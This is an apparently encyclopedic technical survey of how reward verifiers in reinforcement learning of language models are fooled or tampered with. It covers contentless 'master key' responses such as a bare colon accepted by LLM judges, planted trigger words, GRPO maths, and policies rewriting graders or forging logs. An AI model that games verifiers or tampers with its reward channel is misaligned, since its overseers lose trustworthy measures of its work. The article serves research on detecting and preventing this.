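# Adversarial robustness of reward verifiers in reinforcement learning

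## Reward verifiers and what it means to attack one

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model, called the policy, answers a question several times, a reward verifier scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The verifier may be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, or a second language model instructed to judge whether the answer is right. If the verifier accepts some class of wrong answers, the policy can learn to produce them, and the training curves will still look like progress. The adversarial robustness of a verifier is its ability to keep judging answers correctly when a search or training process has pushed them toward high scores.

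The problem predates current language models. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separated the true reward, which the designer intends, from the observed reward, which the learner receives. One of its examples was a boat-racing agent that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. The paper also proved that if the reward can be corrupted in any way, no learner can beat the worst one by more than a factor of two in the worst case. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a solution was correct, and used it only to choose the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to solutions that fool the verifier. *Tulu 3* (Lambert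 and colleagues, 2024) named the method of training with a checking function in place of a learned reward model "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made it popular. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Learned verifiers have since returned because exact checks cover little of medicine, science or open-ended writing.

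### One answer through the reward channel

The reward channel is everything that happens between the policy's response and the reward. In the simplest kind, the first step is answer extraction. *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the response to a grade-school problem, while *DeepSeek-R1* asks the policy to put its final answer in a marked box. If the question is "What is 12 × 7?" and the policy responds "12 × 7 = 84", the extractor returns 84, the checker compares it with the reference answer, also 84, and marks it correct, and the reward is 1.

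If the whole response is a colon, the extractor finds no number, the comparison fails, and the reward is correctly 0.

When a language model replaces the checker, the channel fills a template with the question q, the reference a* and the complete response o, and asks for YES or NO. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) write this judge as a function J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}, with a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO. If the judge answers YES to the same bare colon, the colon gets the same reward as a correct solution. They found that several strong judges accept a bare colon on many questions, and they call such contentless responses master keys. They discovered the problem by accident, when a training run collapsed and the policy produced little except openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding.

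The other links can break too. A response that reads "The answer is 84. I checked it 2 ways" is correct, but a last-number extractor returns 2. The answer key may be wrong. A judge may write "a YES would be a mistake here", and a careless parser may pick out the YES. Even the final sum matters: DeepSeek-AI added a reward for correctness and a reward for proper formatting with equal weight, so a wrong answer inside the right tags still earned something. (That was a deliberate choice, but it is part of what the policy learns from.)

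### Kinds of verifier

Rule-based answer checkers use handwritten rules to decide whether the extracted answer is equivalent to a reference answer, so they cannot work without a reference. They can reject correct answers that are expressed differently from the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a checker will treat as different unless its rules handle unit conversion.

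Execution-based verifiers run the response. For code, a suite of unit tests replaces the reference answer, and the verifier catches only the errors that the tests expose. If the task is to write a multiplication function and the only test calls it with 12 and 7, a function that always returns 84 will pass. Proof checkers such as Lean need a formal statement of the theorem but no reference proof. They check the proof strictly, but Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that they certify only that the proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may still differ from what the problem's author meant.

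Scalar reward models need no reference. A trainer shows the model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

−log [ exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) ],

where s₁ is the model's score for the preferred response and s₂ its score for the rejected one. Only the difference between the two enters the loss, so no particular score means "correct". The preferences often come from another model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times in random order, dropped the pairs with a small difference and kept 66,000, matching the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not simply learn to like long answers. It then used this kind of reward in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, having found that more steps could lead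 to reward hacking, in which the verifier's reward climbs while true quality stalls or falls.

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned verifier that scores every step of a solution. It can do this without a reference, and it can in principle catch a derivation like "12 × 7 = 12 + 72 = 84", which reaches the correct answer through a nonsensical step.

Prompted judges are general-purpose language models given an instruction and a template, and they can work with or without a reference. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that score one response at a time, like the one in the 12 × 7 example, from those that compare two or rank several. A fine-tuned verifier is the same sort of model trained further on labelled verdicts. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on 160,000 examples, each with a question, response, reference and label. The labels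 came from a larger language model, so any response it wrongly accepted was labelled correct in the training set.

Learned verifiers also differ in the form of their output. A discriminative verifier gives a score or class directly, while a generative verifier gives its verdict as text, often after some written reasoning. Some systems combine different kinds of verifier. The hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested runs a rule-based check first and sends only the rejected responses to a model. This recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but the hybrid accepts everything that either part accepts, so the model can still accept a response that the rules reject, such as the colon.

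### False positives, false negatives and what training does with them

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers accepted. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers accepted, so the false negative rate is 1 − TPR. Both rates depend on what the designer means by "correct". The derivation through 12 + 72 counts as a true positive if only the final number matters and as a false positive if the reasoning should be valid. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their training solutions by final answer alone, so some solutions with flawed reasoning were labelled correct.

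Many studies instead report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision can be misleading because it also depends on how often the policy is right. A verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 99.4% on a policy that is right 90% of the time, but 67% on a policy that is right 10% of the time.

What a false positive does in training depends on the algorithm. The usual one in this literature is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The policy samples n answers to one question, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to rₙ, and each answer receives an advantage

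Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ).

An update then makes tokens more likely if they come from answers with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from answers with a negative advantage. Suppose the policy samples four answers to 12 × 7, one of them correct. The table gives the advantages under a sound verifier and under one that accepts the colon. The standard deviation is computed over these four rewards.

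| Answer | Reward, sound verifier | Advantage | Reward, colon accepted | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| : | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 82 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The colon's advantage has risen from −0.58 to +1.00, the same as that of the correct answer, whose advantage has fallen by more than a third. Training also penalizes the two wrong numbers more strongly than before, although the verifier scored both correctly.

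The problem is worse on a question that the policy cannot yet solve. If all four answers in the group are wrong, a sound verifier scores each one zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If one of those answers is a colon and the verifier accepts it, it receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would. If all four answers are accepted colons, the advantages are zero again, so nothing in the reward moves the policy away from answering with colons. Only GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy remains, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports replacing that copy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

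With a process reward model, Shao and colleagues normalise the step scores across the whole group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. An overrated step therefore raises the advantage of every earlier token, including those in a mistaken step.

### Who attacks, and with what access

An attack on a reward verifier in reinforcement learning need not involve a deliberate attacker. The policy samples answers, some of which contain an exploit (a pattern that earns reward without the property the reward is meant to measure), and the update makes that pattern more common. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) call the policy an adaptive adversary in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which studies attacks and adversarial training for search systems and reward models together. The term describes the pressure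 on the verifier and implies no motive. The policy has access only to scores, and only for the answers it happens to sample.

That last condition is a real restriction, and *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) builds its threat model on it. The paper searches for strings that a policy could plausibly emit, and measures plausibility by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each position. Its strings have perplexities between 1 and 100, whereas it puts those of strings from gradient-based attacks at a million or more. A three-token response has a probability of about one in a thousand at perplexity 10, one in a million at perplexity 100, and 10⁻¹⁸ at perplexity one million. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, generated some 5.3 million samples in training (10,400 steps of 512 answers). In a run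 of that size, the response at perplexity 10 would appear thousands of times and the one at perplexity 100 about five times, while the one at perplexity one million would almost certainly never appear. However, Li and colleagues computed perplexity under the model they were searching, and a policy from another family may give the same strings quite different probabilities.

A tester imitates the policy to find exploits before the policy finds them in training, and can have any level of access to the verifier. A tester with no access sends a fixed list of suspicious responses and counts how many pass. One who can see scores can search by repeatedly editing a response and keeping the edits that raise the score. Tamber and colleagues ran such searches with 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or as many as 131,072 candidates for a single text, and they warn that smaller budgets make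 verifiers look more robust than they are. A tester with the weights can compute gradients, which indicate the token swaps likely to raise the score most. Li and colleagues' method requires access between these last two levels, because it reads the model's next-token probabilities but needs no gradients. A tester with more access finds more faults, but also more faults that no policy would ever find. A report that a verifier resisted attack is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the tester's access and search budget.

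An outside attacker is a person who deliberately writes text to sway a judge. Al Masoud and colleagues list work of this kind by Raina and colleagues, on language models that grade texts, and by Shi and colleagues, on injected instructions that make a judge pick the attacker's response. The attacker may have no access to the judge and may have to develop the text on a different model and hope it also works on the judge. Unlike a policy, the attacker can use strings that no model would produce by chance. A successful attack therefore proves that the verifier has a fault but doesn't show whether a policy would find that fault during training.

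### Fooling a verifier and altering it

In all the cases so far, the answer exploits the verifier's normal behavior. A policy with access to files or a command line may also be able to tamper with the verification. If the number 84 is stored in a file that the policy can write to, the policy can edit the file.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use "tampering" only for improper influence on the reward process itself, which excludes gaming a reward function. They distinguish influence on the reward function, such as a coding agent rewriting its grader, from influence on the information that reaches it, such as the agent forging a log that the grader reads. In their analysis, an agent has an incentive to tamper only if it can cause the change and the change raises its observed reward, so a policy that can only write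 text into a response field cannot alter a grader that never executes what it reads. Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction, naming four points at which errors enter the training loop: the reference, the extraction and configuration, the checker or judge, and any access that lets the policy change the verifier or its environment.

Researchers can tell the two apart by restoring the whole reward channel from a clean copy and scoring the same response again. If the response fooled the verifier, the clean copy will accept it again, though perhaps not every time if the verifier samples its verdicts. If the policy had altered the channel, the clean copy will reject the response. The two problems need different repairs, because file permissions won't stop the colon from fooling a judge, and a better judge won't stop a policy from editing a writable answer key.

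### When an attack counts as a success

An attack on a verifier that accepts or rejects succeeds if it turns a correct rejection into an acceptance while the answer stays wrong. Li and colleagues define this precisely for judges that reply in one word. Let F be the judge's raw score for "No" minus its raw score for "Yes". A wrong response starts with F above zero, and the attack succeeds if inserting the string brings F below zero. They count successes only over questions on which the judge rejected the original response, so that its ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks. Whether the answer is still wrong also needs checking. When they searched for strings tailored to one specialised judge, 526 candidates flipped the verdict, but 491 of them contained the reference answer, so the judge was right to accept those.

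The measured rate depends heavily on where the string goes and whether the rate is for one string or a set. The string can replace the whole response, so that the judge sees only ":", or follow an intact wrong solution, as in "12 × 7 = 82 :". Replacement is a worst case, and Li and colleagues state that its rates do not estimate how often a policy would produce the string. If each of ten strings passes on 10% of questions, the share of questions on which at least one passes can range from 10%, if they all work on the same questions, to 100%, if they never overlap. Researchers report both the single-string rate and this combined rate as the false positive rate.

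Scalar reward models have no threshold between accept and reject, so a successful attack has to be defined by comparing scores. Tamber and colleagues edit a rejected response and count a success when it outscores the chosen one. For unrelated sentences inserted into a good response, they use a much weaker criterion and count any rise in score. GRPO, however, can reward an exploit that fails the stricter test, because it favours any answer that scores above its group's average. Suppose a reward model scores the four answers to 12 × 7 at 2.0 for the correct one, 1.5 for a padded wrong one and 0 for the other two. The padded answer scores below the correct one but above the group's mean of 0.875, so it receives an advantage of +0.70.

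All of these tests are static, meaning the answers are fixed and no policy is learning. In a closed-loop test, a policy trains against the verifier and nobody supplies attack strings, so a successful attack has to be detected during the run. The usual method is to record an oracle reward, a more trusted score that isn't used in training, alongside the training reward. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the oracle. When the training reward keeps rising while the oracle reward stalls or falls, the policy has found something that the verifier accepts and the oracle does not. The oracle is also a fallible model, so when both rewards rise together, the policy may be improving or may have found an answer that both wrongly accept.

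## Which verifier errors training amplifies: theory and planted errors

Training can make progress with a verifier that accepts a third of all wrong answers, and collapse with one that at first accepts very few. The outcome depends mostly on whether the policy can control the error. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at random, no wrong answer earns more reward on average than another, but if it accepts every answer that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to include that word.

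*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the FPR and TPR stay constant throughout training. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or answer, such as a format or a keyword, so the rates change as the policy's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

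### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose a verifier makes only random errors, and a policy answers some question correctly with probability a. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns it with probability FPR. The policy's mean reward on the question is therefore

m = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR = FPR + aJ, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

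GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's mean reward, m. If a fraction a of the answers are correct, a correct answer's reward is on average (1 − FNR) − m = J(1 − a) above the mean, and a wrong answer's is Ja below it, where J = TPR − FPR. With a perfect verifier, these distances would be 1 − a and a, so random errors shrink the whole signal by the factor J.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(m(1 − m)). In a large group, the expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on this result. Gupta and Joshi quote error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives J for both verifiers, and J/σ for a question the policy gets right half the time and one it gets right a tenth of the time.

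| Verifier | FPR | FNR | J | J/σ at a = 0.5 | J/σ at a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 1.80 | 3.14 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The language-model verifier halves the signal on the easier question and cuts it to less than a third on the harder one. On the harder question, it accepts many wrong answers, which adds variance to the rewards that a perfect verifier would not add.

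Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation of motion. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, ṗ its rate of change and η the learning rate, then

ṗ = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Apart from the minus sign, everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers falls or rises. When J is positive, the share falls toward zero. When J is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, so training doesn't favor either. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward and eventually replace the correct ones. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. By that rule, training would take about twice as long with the language-model verifier and about 12% longer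 with the rule checker, though the table suggests a slowdown closer to threefold on the hard question, at least at first. The equation also gives no change at p = 1, so a policy that never solves a question cannot learn to solve it this way.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python, scored its programs with unit tests and flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems started at about 12.8%. After 1,410 steps it was 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1, so the boundary is about where the theory predicts. But accuracy also differed between two settings with the same J of 0.3, reaching 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The division by σ may explain this difference. For a question that the model solves at the starting rate, J/σ is 1.56 in the false-negative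 setting and 0.68 in the false-positive one. All the runs stopped after two passes through the data, which is too soon to tell whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

They might not always do so. Many training runs keep GRPO's KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy however long training runs. Some models also tolerate less noise than the theory predicts. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards of 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% flipped, against 75.85% with clean rewards.

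In one odd exception, a policy improved even though J was zero. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposal is that the algorithm's clipping of large updates amplifies behaviors the model already has. Another is that the benchmark was in the model's training data. When shown the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. Under either explanation, a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that J is positive.

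### When an exploit pays

If the verifier accepts one kind of wrong answer with probability e, the expected reward for that answer differs from the group mean by e − m, where m is the policy's current mean reward. An update therefore reinforces the wrong answer when e exceeds m. Rad and colleagues take this rule from the replicator dynamics of evolutionary theory, in which types that do better than average become more common.

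If errors are random, no wrong answer can pass this test, because every wrong answer has e = FPR, and m = FPR + aJ is higher whenever J and a are both positive. A systematic error can pass it even when the overall FPR is tiny. Suppose a verifier has an FPR of 1%. Training suppresses every kind of wrong answer if the verifier accepts 1% of each. But if it always accepts one kind, which makes up 1% of the wrong answers, then e is 1 for that kind and it is rewarded at least as often as a correct answer.

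An exploit's advantage depends on how well the policy already performs. The table gives e − m for two exploits, one that the verifier accepts 60% of the time and one that it accepts 15% of the time. In each case, the exploit makes up 1% of the policy's answers and the verifier makes no other errors.

| Policy's chance of a correct answer | e − m, exploit accepted 60% | e − m, exploit accepted 15% |
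|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.11 | −0.55 |
| 10% | +0.49 | +0.05 |
| 0% | +0.59 | +0.15 |

On the easy question, both exploits earn less reward on average than honest attempts. On the hard one, even the weak exploit earns more, because most honest attempts earn nothing. If the policy never solves a question, any exploit the verifier sometimes accepts will earn more than honest attempts. The same verifier may therefore look safe on questions the policy can handle but be unsafe on harder ones.

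False negatives make exploits even more attractive. The language-model verifier in the first table accepts 83.8% of correct answers, so an exploit that it accepted 95% of the time would get more reward on average than correct answers on every question, easy or hard.

The condition gives the direction of the push but little information about its size. Training has few chances to reinforce an exploit that the policy rarely samples. In the equations Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO without a KL penalty, the probabilities of common kinds of answer also change faster than those of rare ones. A rare exploit can therefore become less likely relative to a common correct method, even though both earn more than the mean reward.

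Nor does the condition say what happens to correct answers while the exploit grows. Skalse and colleagues gave the general problem a definition in 2022: a proxy reward is hackable if some pair of policies exists in which one has the higher proxy reward and the lower true reward. That such a pair exists doesn't mean training will move from one to the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does, for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are exploits. For correct answers (G), exploits (H) and rejected answers (N), let s be the gradient of the log-probability of that group, meaning the change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest. The exploits' share grows exactly when

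(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so exploits that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones are even stronger in the exploits, in which case learning to answer correctly also teaches the policy to exploit the verifier. In a small simulation, reward and correctness rose together when exploits began as 10% of accepted answers. When exploits began at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

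Moya and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record which of these is happening. Even a record with all the gradients and probabilities would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting the exploits requires separate information about correctness, so the experiments below all track an oracle reward.

### Planted triggers: delay, plateau and collapse

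With a natural verifier, researchers seldom know the true reward of every answer, so some experiments define the true reward themselves. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one learned reward model as the "gold" standard, optimised against another, and derived scaling laws for how the gold reward falls as optimisation continues. More recent studies start from an exact or trusted verifier and plant a known error in it.

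Egashira and colleagues did this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers per question, and then tested them on new sums. Before this training, a single answer was right about 21% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B and 16% for OLMo3-7B.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
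| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered scores by 1.5 to 13.5 points. The two trigger words have the same form but very different results because of what the policy writes along with each word. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opens with the word and then does the arithmetic, mostly correctly. It stops improving because the verifier soon accepts almost everything, which leaves no reward differences within a group to learn from. A policy rewarded for "python" writes something that looks like code, followed by a made-up output, and eventually loses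 the ability to add.

The "python" trigger did much less harm when it was less reliable. When it fired 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen policy got worse for about 100 steps before it began to recover. When it fired half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a clean verifier. This fits the condition e > m. The runs began with a mean reward of about 0.2, so a trigger with an average reward of 0.5 would at first earn more than trying to solve the sums, but would lose that advantage once the policy solved half of them.

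The number of wrong answers that a planted error let through poorly predicted how much it damaged the policy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepts near misses, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but produced a worse policy, apparently because it pushed the policy steadily in one direction.

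Systematic false negatives did far less harm, since a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo filled its replies with repeated English words, which confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though later than they otherwise would have.

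Moya and colleagues produced a collapse by making the exploit easier than the task. They asked Qwen2-0.5B to replace a string of digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers the verifier rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

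### Which triggers a policy picks up

A trigger that the verifier always accepts has e = 1, so using it should increase the expected reward on any question that the policy does not already answer perfectly. Yet policies do not learn to use some of these triggers. To find out which, Egashira and colleagues collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers and trained 51 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. They compared the results with the phrase's initial frequency and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would receive from a perfect verifier.

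The phrase "reason step by" was common (12.8% of answers) and tended to appear in worse-than-average answers. Rewarding it led the policy to repeat its instructions endlessly, and the policy's true reward ended at 0.02. "To the result" was about as common but tended to appear in good answers, and that run levelled off at 0.68. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse-than-average answers but was rarer at the start (5.9% of the untrained model's answers). The policy dropped the phrase and reached 0.89, close to the result with a clean verifier. In that run, correct methods grew faster than the exploit, as the GRPO equations allow. A policy may also never produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training and learned as though the verifier were sound.

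Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a model takes to discover a planted verifier error in open-ended writing. One language-model judge scored each response against a rubric of written criteria. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the response contained a planted feature, which was either particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed output format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on an instruction-following task and a medical task, for eight runs in total. They defined the start of hacking as the step by which both the gap between the two rewards and the spread of the feature among high-scoring responses had passed set thresholds.

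Six runs were hacked, starting between step 68 and step 478. The policy never adopted blessings on the instruction task or the fixed format on the medical task. Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often each feature accompanied good responses in the first 60 steps. On both tasks, the policy sooner exploited the features that accompanied good responses more often, though this pattern rests on only six runs. The earliest case had an odds ratio of 1.02, meaning practically no association, and the latest had one of 0.53.

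Once discovered, an exploit seems to spread faster if the policy can carry it out reliably. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the planted format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format was also the slowest to spread. The hacked policies did worse at their own tasks. On a medical benchmark, training with the clean judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

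Together, the two studies suggest a trade-off between how easily a feature spreads and how much damage it does. A feature that accompanies good answers spreads easily because training on correct work also reinforces it, but a policy that adopts it can still give good answers. One that accompanies bad answers spreads only if it is common from the start, but it then does far more damage.

### Verifiers that flatter and verifiers that are merely wrong

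A planted keyword is a crude error, whereas real verifiers more often measure something close to the intended quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) plants errors of this subtler kind. The policy being trained explains decisions made by access-control rules, which allow or block a request according to ten features such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The exact reward measures how well the features cited in an explanation match these sets, so it depends on the reasoning as well as the verdict.

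They then corrupted the verifier in seven ways and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The exact verifier supplied the true (oracle) reward, which started at 0.731 on unseen rules. The table gives its value at the end of training, with two numbers where they ran two seeds.

| Verifier used in training | What it gets wrong | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
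| Sufficiency | Rewards citing enough features, ignores surplus ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Rewards covering the true reasons, ignores surplus ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | Misreads at random which features the answer cites | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | As above | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | As above | 0.641 |
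| Stale rules | Lacks one of the current rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Reads the citations with a model | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency and recall verifiers, the policy learned to pad its explanations, citing about eight features where three would do. The sufficiency verifier's reward approached its maximum as true quality fell. Under the outcome-only verifier, the policy almost always got the decision right, so nearly every answer earned full reward and 137 of the 150 updates carried no signal, much as in the "Certainly" runs. The stale and coarse verifiers often gave the wrong score but usually ranked two explanations correctly, and GRPO relies mostly on the ranking.

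Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes by auditing the verifier's rankings before training. They also found that, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that score answers too high on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that score them too low. Their explanation is that scoring too high rewards bad answers that the policy can then learn to produce, while scoring too low mostly leaves good answers unrewarded.

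The noisy runs seem to conflict with the claim that random errors only slow learning down, since at 15% noise the policy ended below where it started. However, these errors don't quite fit the J analysis. The noise is applied to each of ten features separately, so at 15% it corrupts about 80% of answers, and the reward is a graded score instead of a yes or no. The optimiser also mattered. Without a limit on the size of updates, the same noise level reduced true reward to 0.083.

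The direction of these results replicated more consistently than their size. In ten further runs on different software, some with another model, the sufficiency verifier always lowered true reward, and in seven the drop exceeded two standard errors. But the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, against about 0.22 in the original runs, and several planned tests failed to explain the difference. The ratio between generous and harsh verifiers was 3.2 the second time, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

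### The same wrong answer on many questions

So far the condition e > m has applied to one question at a time. A policy uses the same parameters for all its questions, so a habit that earns reward on one can spread to others, where the verifier may reject it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication questions, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong two-digit string per question. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong string while the FPR stayed constant.

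In theory, training need not favour exploits at all. At the exact optimum with a KL penalty, the probability of each answer y to a question x is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference policy, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. All accepted answers have the same reward, so their probabilities rise by the same factor, and the ratio of exploits to correct answers stays where it was. Actual training departed from this in both directions. Before training, exploits made up 12.8% of rewarded answers. When every question accepted a different wrong string, training cut the figure to 2.5%. When all 64 accepted the same one, it averaged 16.0% after training, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO on sampled answers the growth was much clearer, an average rise of 66 percentage points.

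The explanation resembles the single-question condition. Questions where the verifier accepts the string push its probability up, and questions where the verifier rejects it push it down. Li, Pandey and Chen show that, under simplifying assumptions, the net push is upward when the share of questions where the string is accepted, weighted by how often the policy gives the string on each question, exceeds the policy's pass rate. The effect disappeared when they gave every question its own copy of the network, so that training on one question couldn't affect the others.

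One consequence is that two patches that remove equally many accepted wrong answers can affect training differently. In one comparison, the first patch closed a single hole common to all questions, and the second closed scattered holes. After training, the policy trained with the common hole closed was more accurate than the other by 8 points at one learning rate and by 38 at a higher one. It is uncertain how far this result generalizes, because the approximation leaves out effects about as large as the one it describes, and even the scattered exploits grew at the two highest learning rates.

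### From planted errors to natural ones

Experiments with planted errors show what training does with a given exploit, but not how many working verifiers contain one. In most of these experiments, the researchers also made sure that the policy would encounter the exploit. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that the model already used, Moya and colleagues taught the exploit before reinforcement learning began, and Li, Pandey and Chen put demonstrations of it in 3% of the initial training target. We still know little about how long a policy would take to find a rare natural exploit. Wang and colleagues' policies never exploited two of the biases, but they might have in a longer run.

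A verifier with a planted rule to accept "python" is also as easy to fool at step 500 as at step 1, whereas a learned judge may become easier to fool as the policy's writing changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, done outside reinforcement learning, in which a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

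Natural verifiers probably have several faults at once, and these can interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule that rejects English with the one that rewards "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese and never used the English word, so its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely. The policies in all these studies were small, mostly between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were far simpler than those that require learned verifiers.

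Researchers have found mixed effects when they followed naturally occurring verifier errors through training. Some judges have caused policies to collapse, as one would expect from the results with planted triggers. But Gupta and Joshi report a case in which unit tests with real gaps inflated the training reward over 800 steps without changing accuracy on held-out tests.

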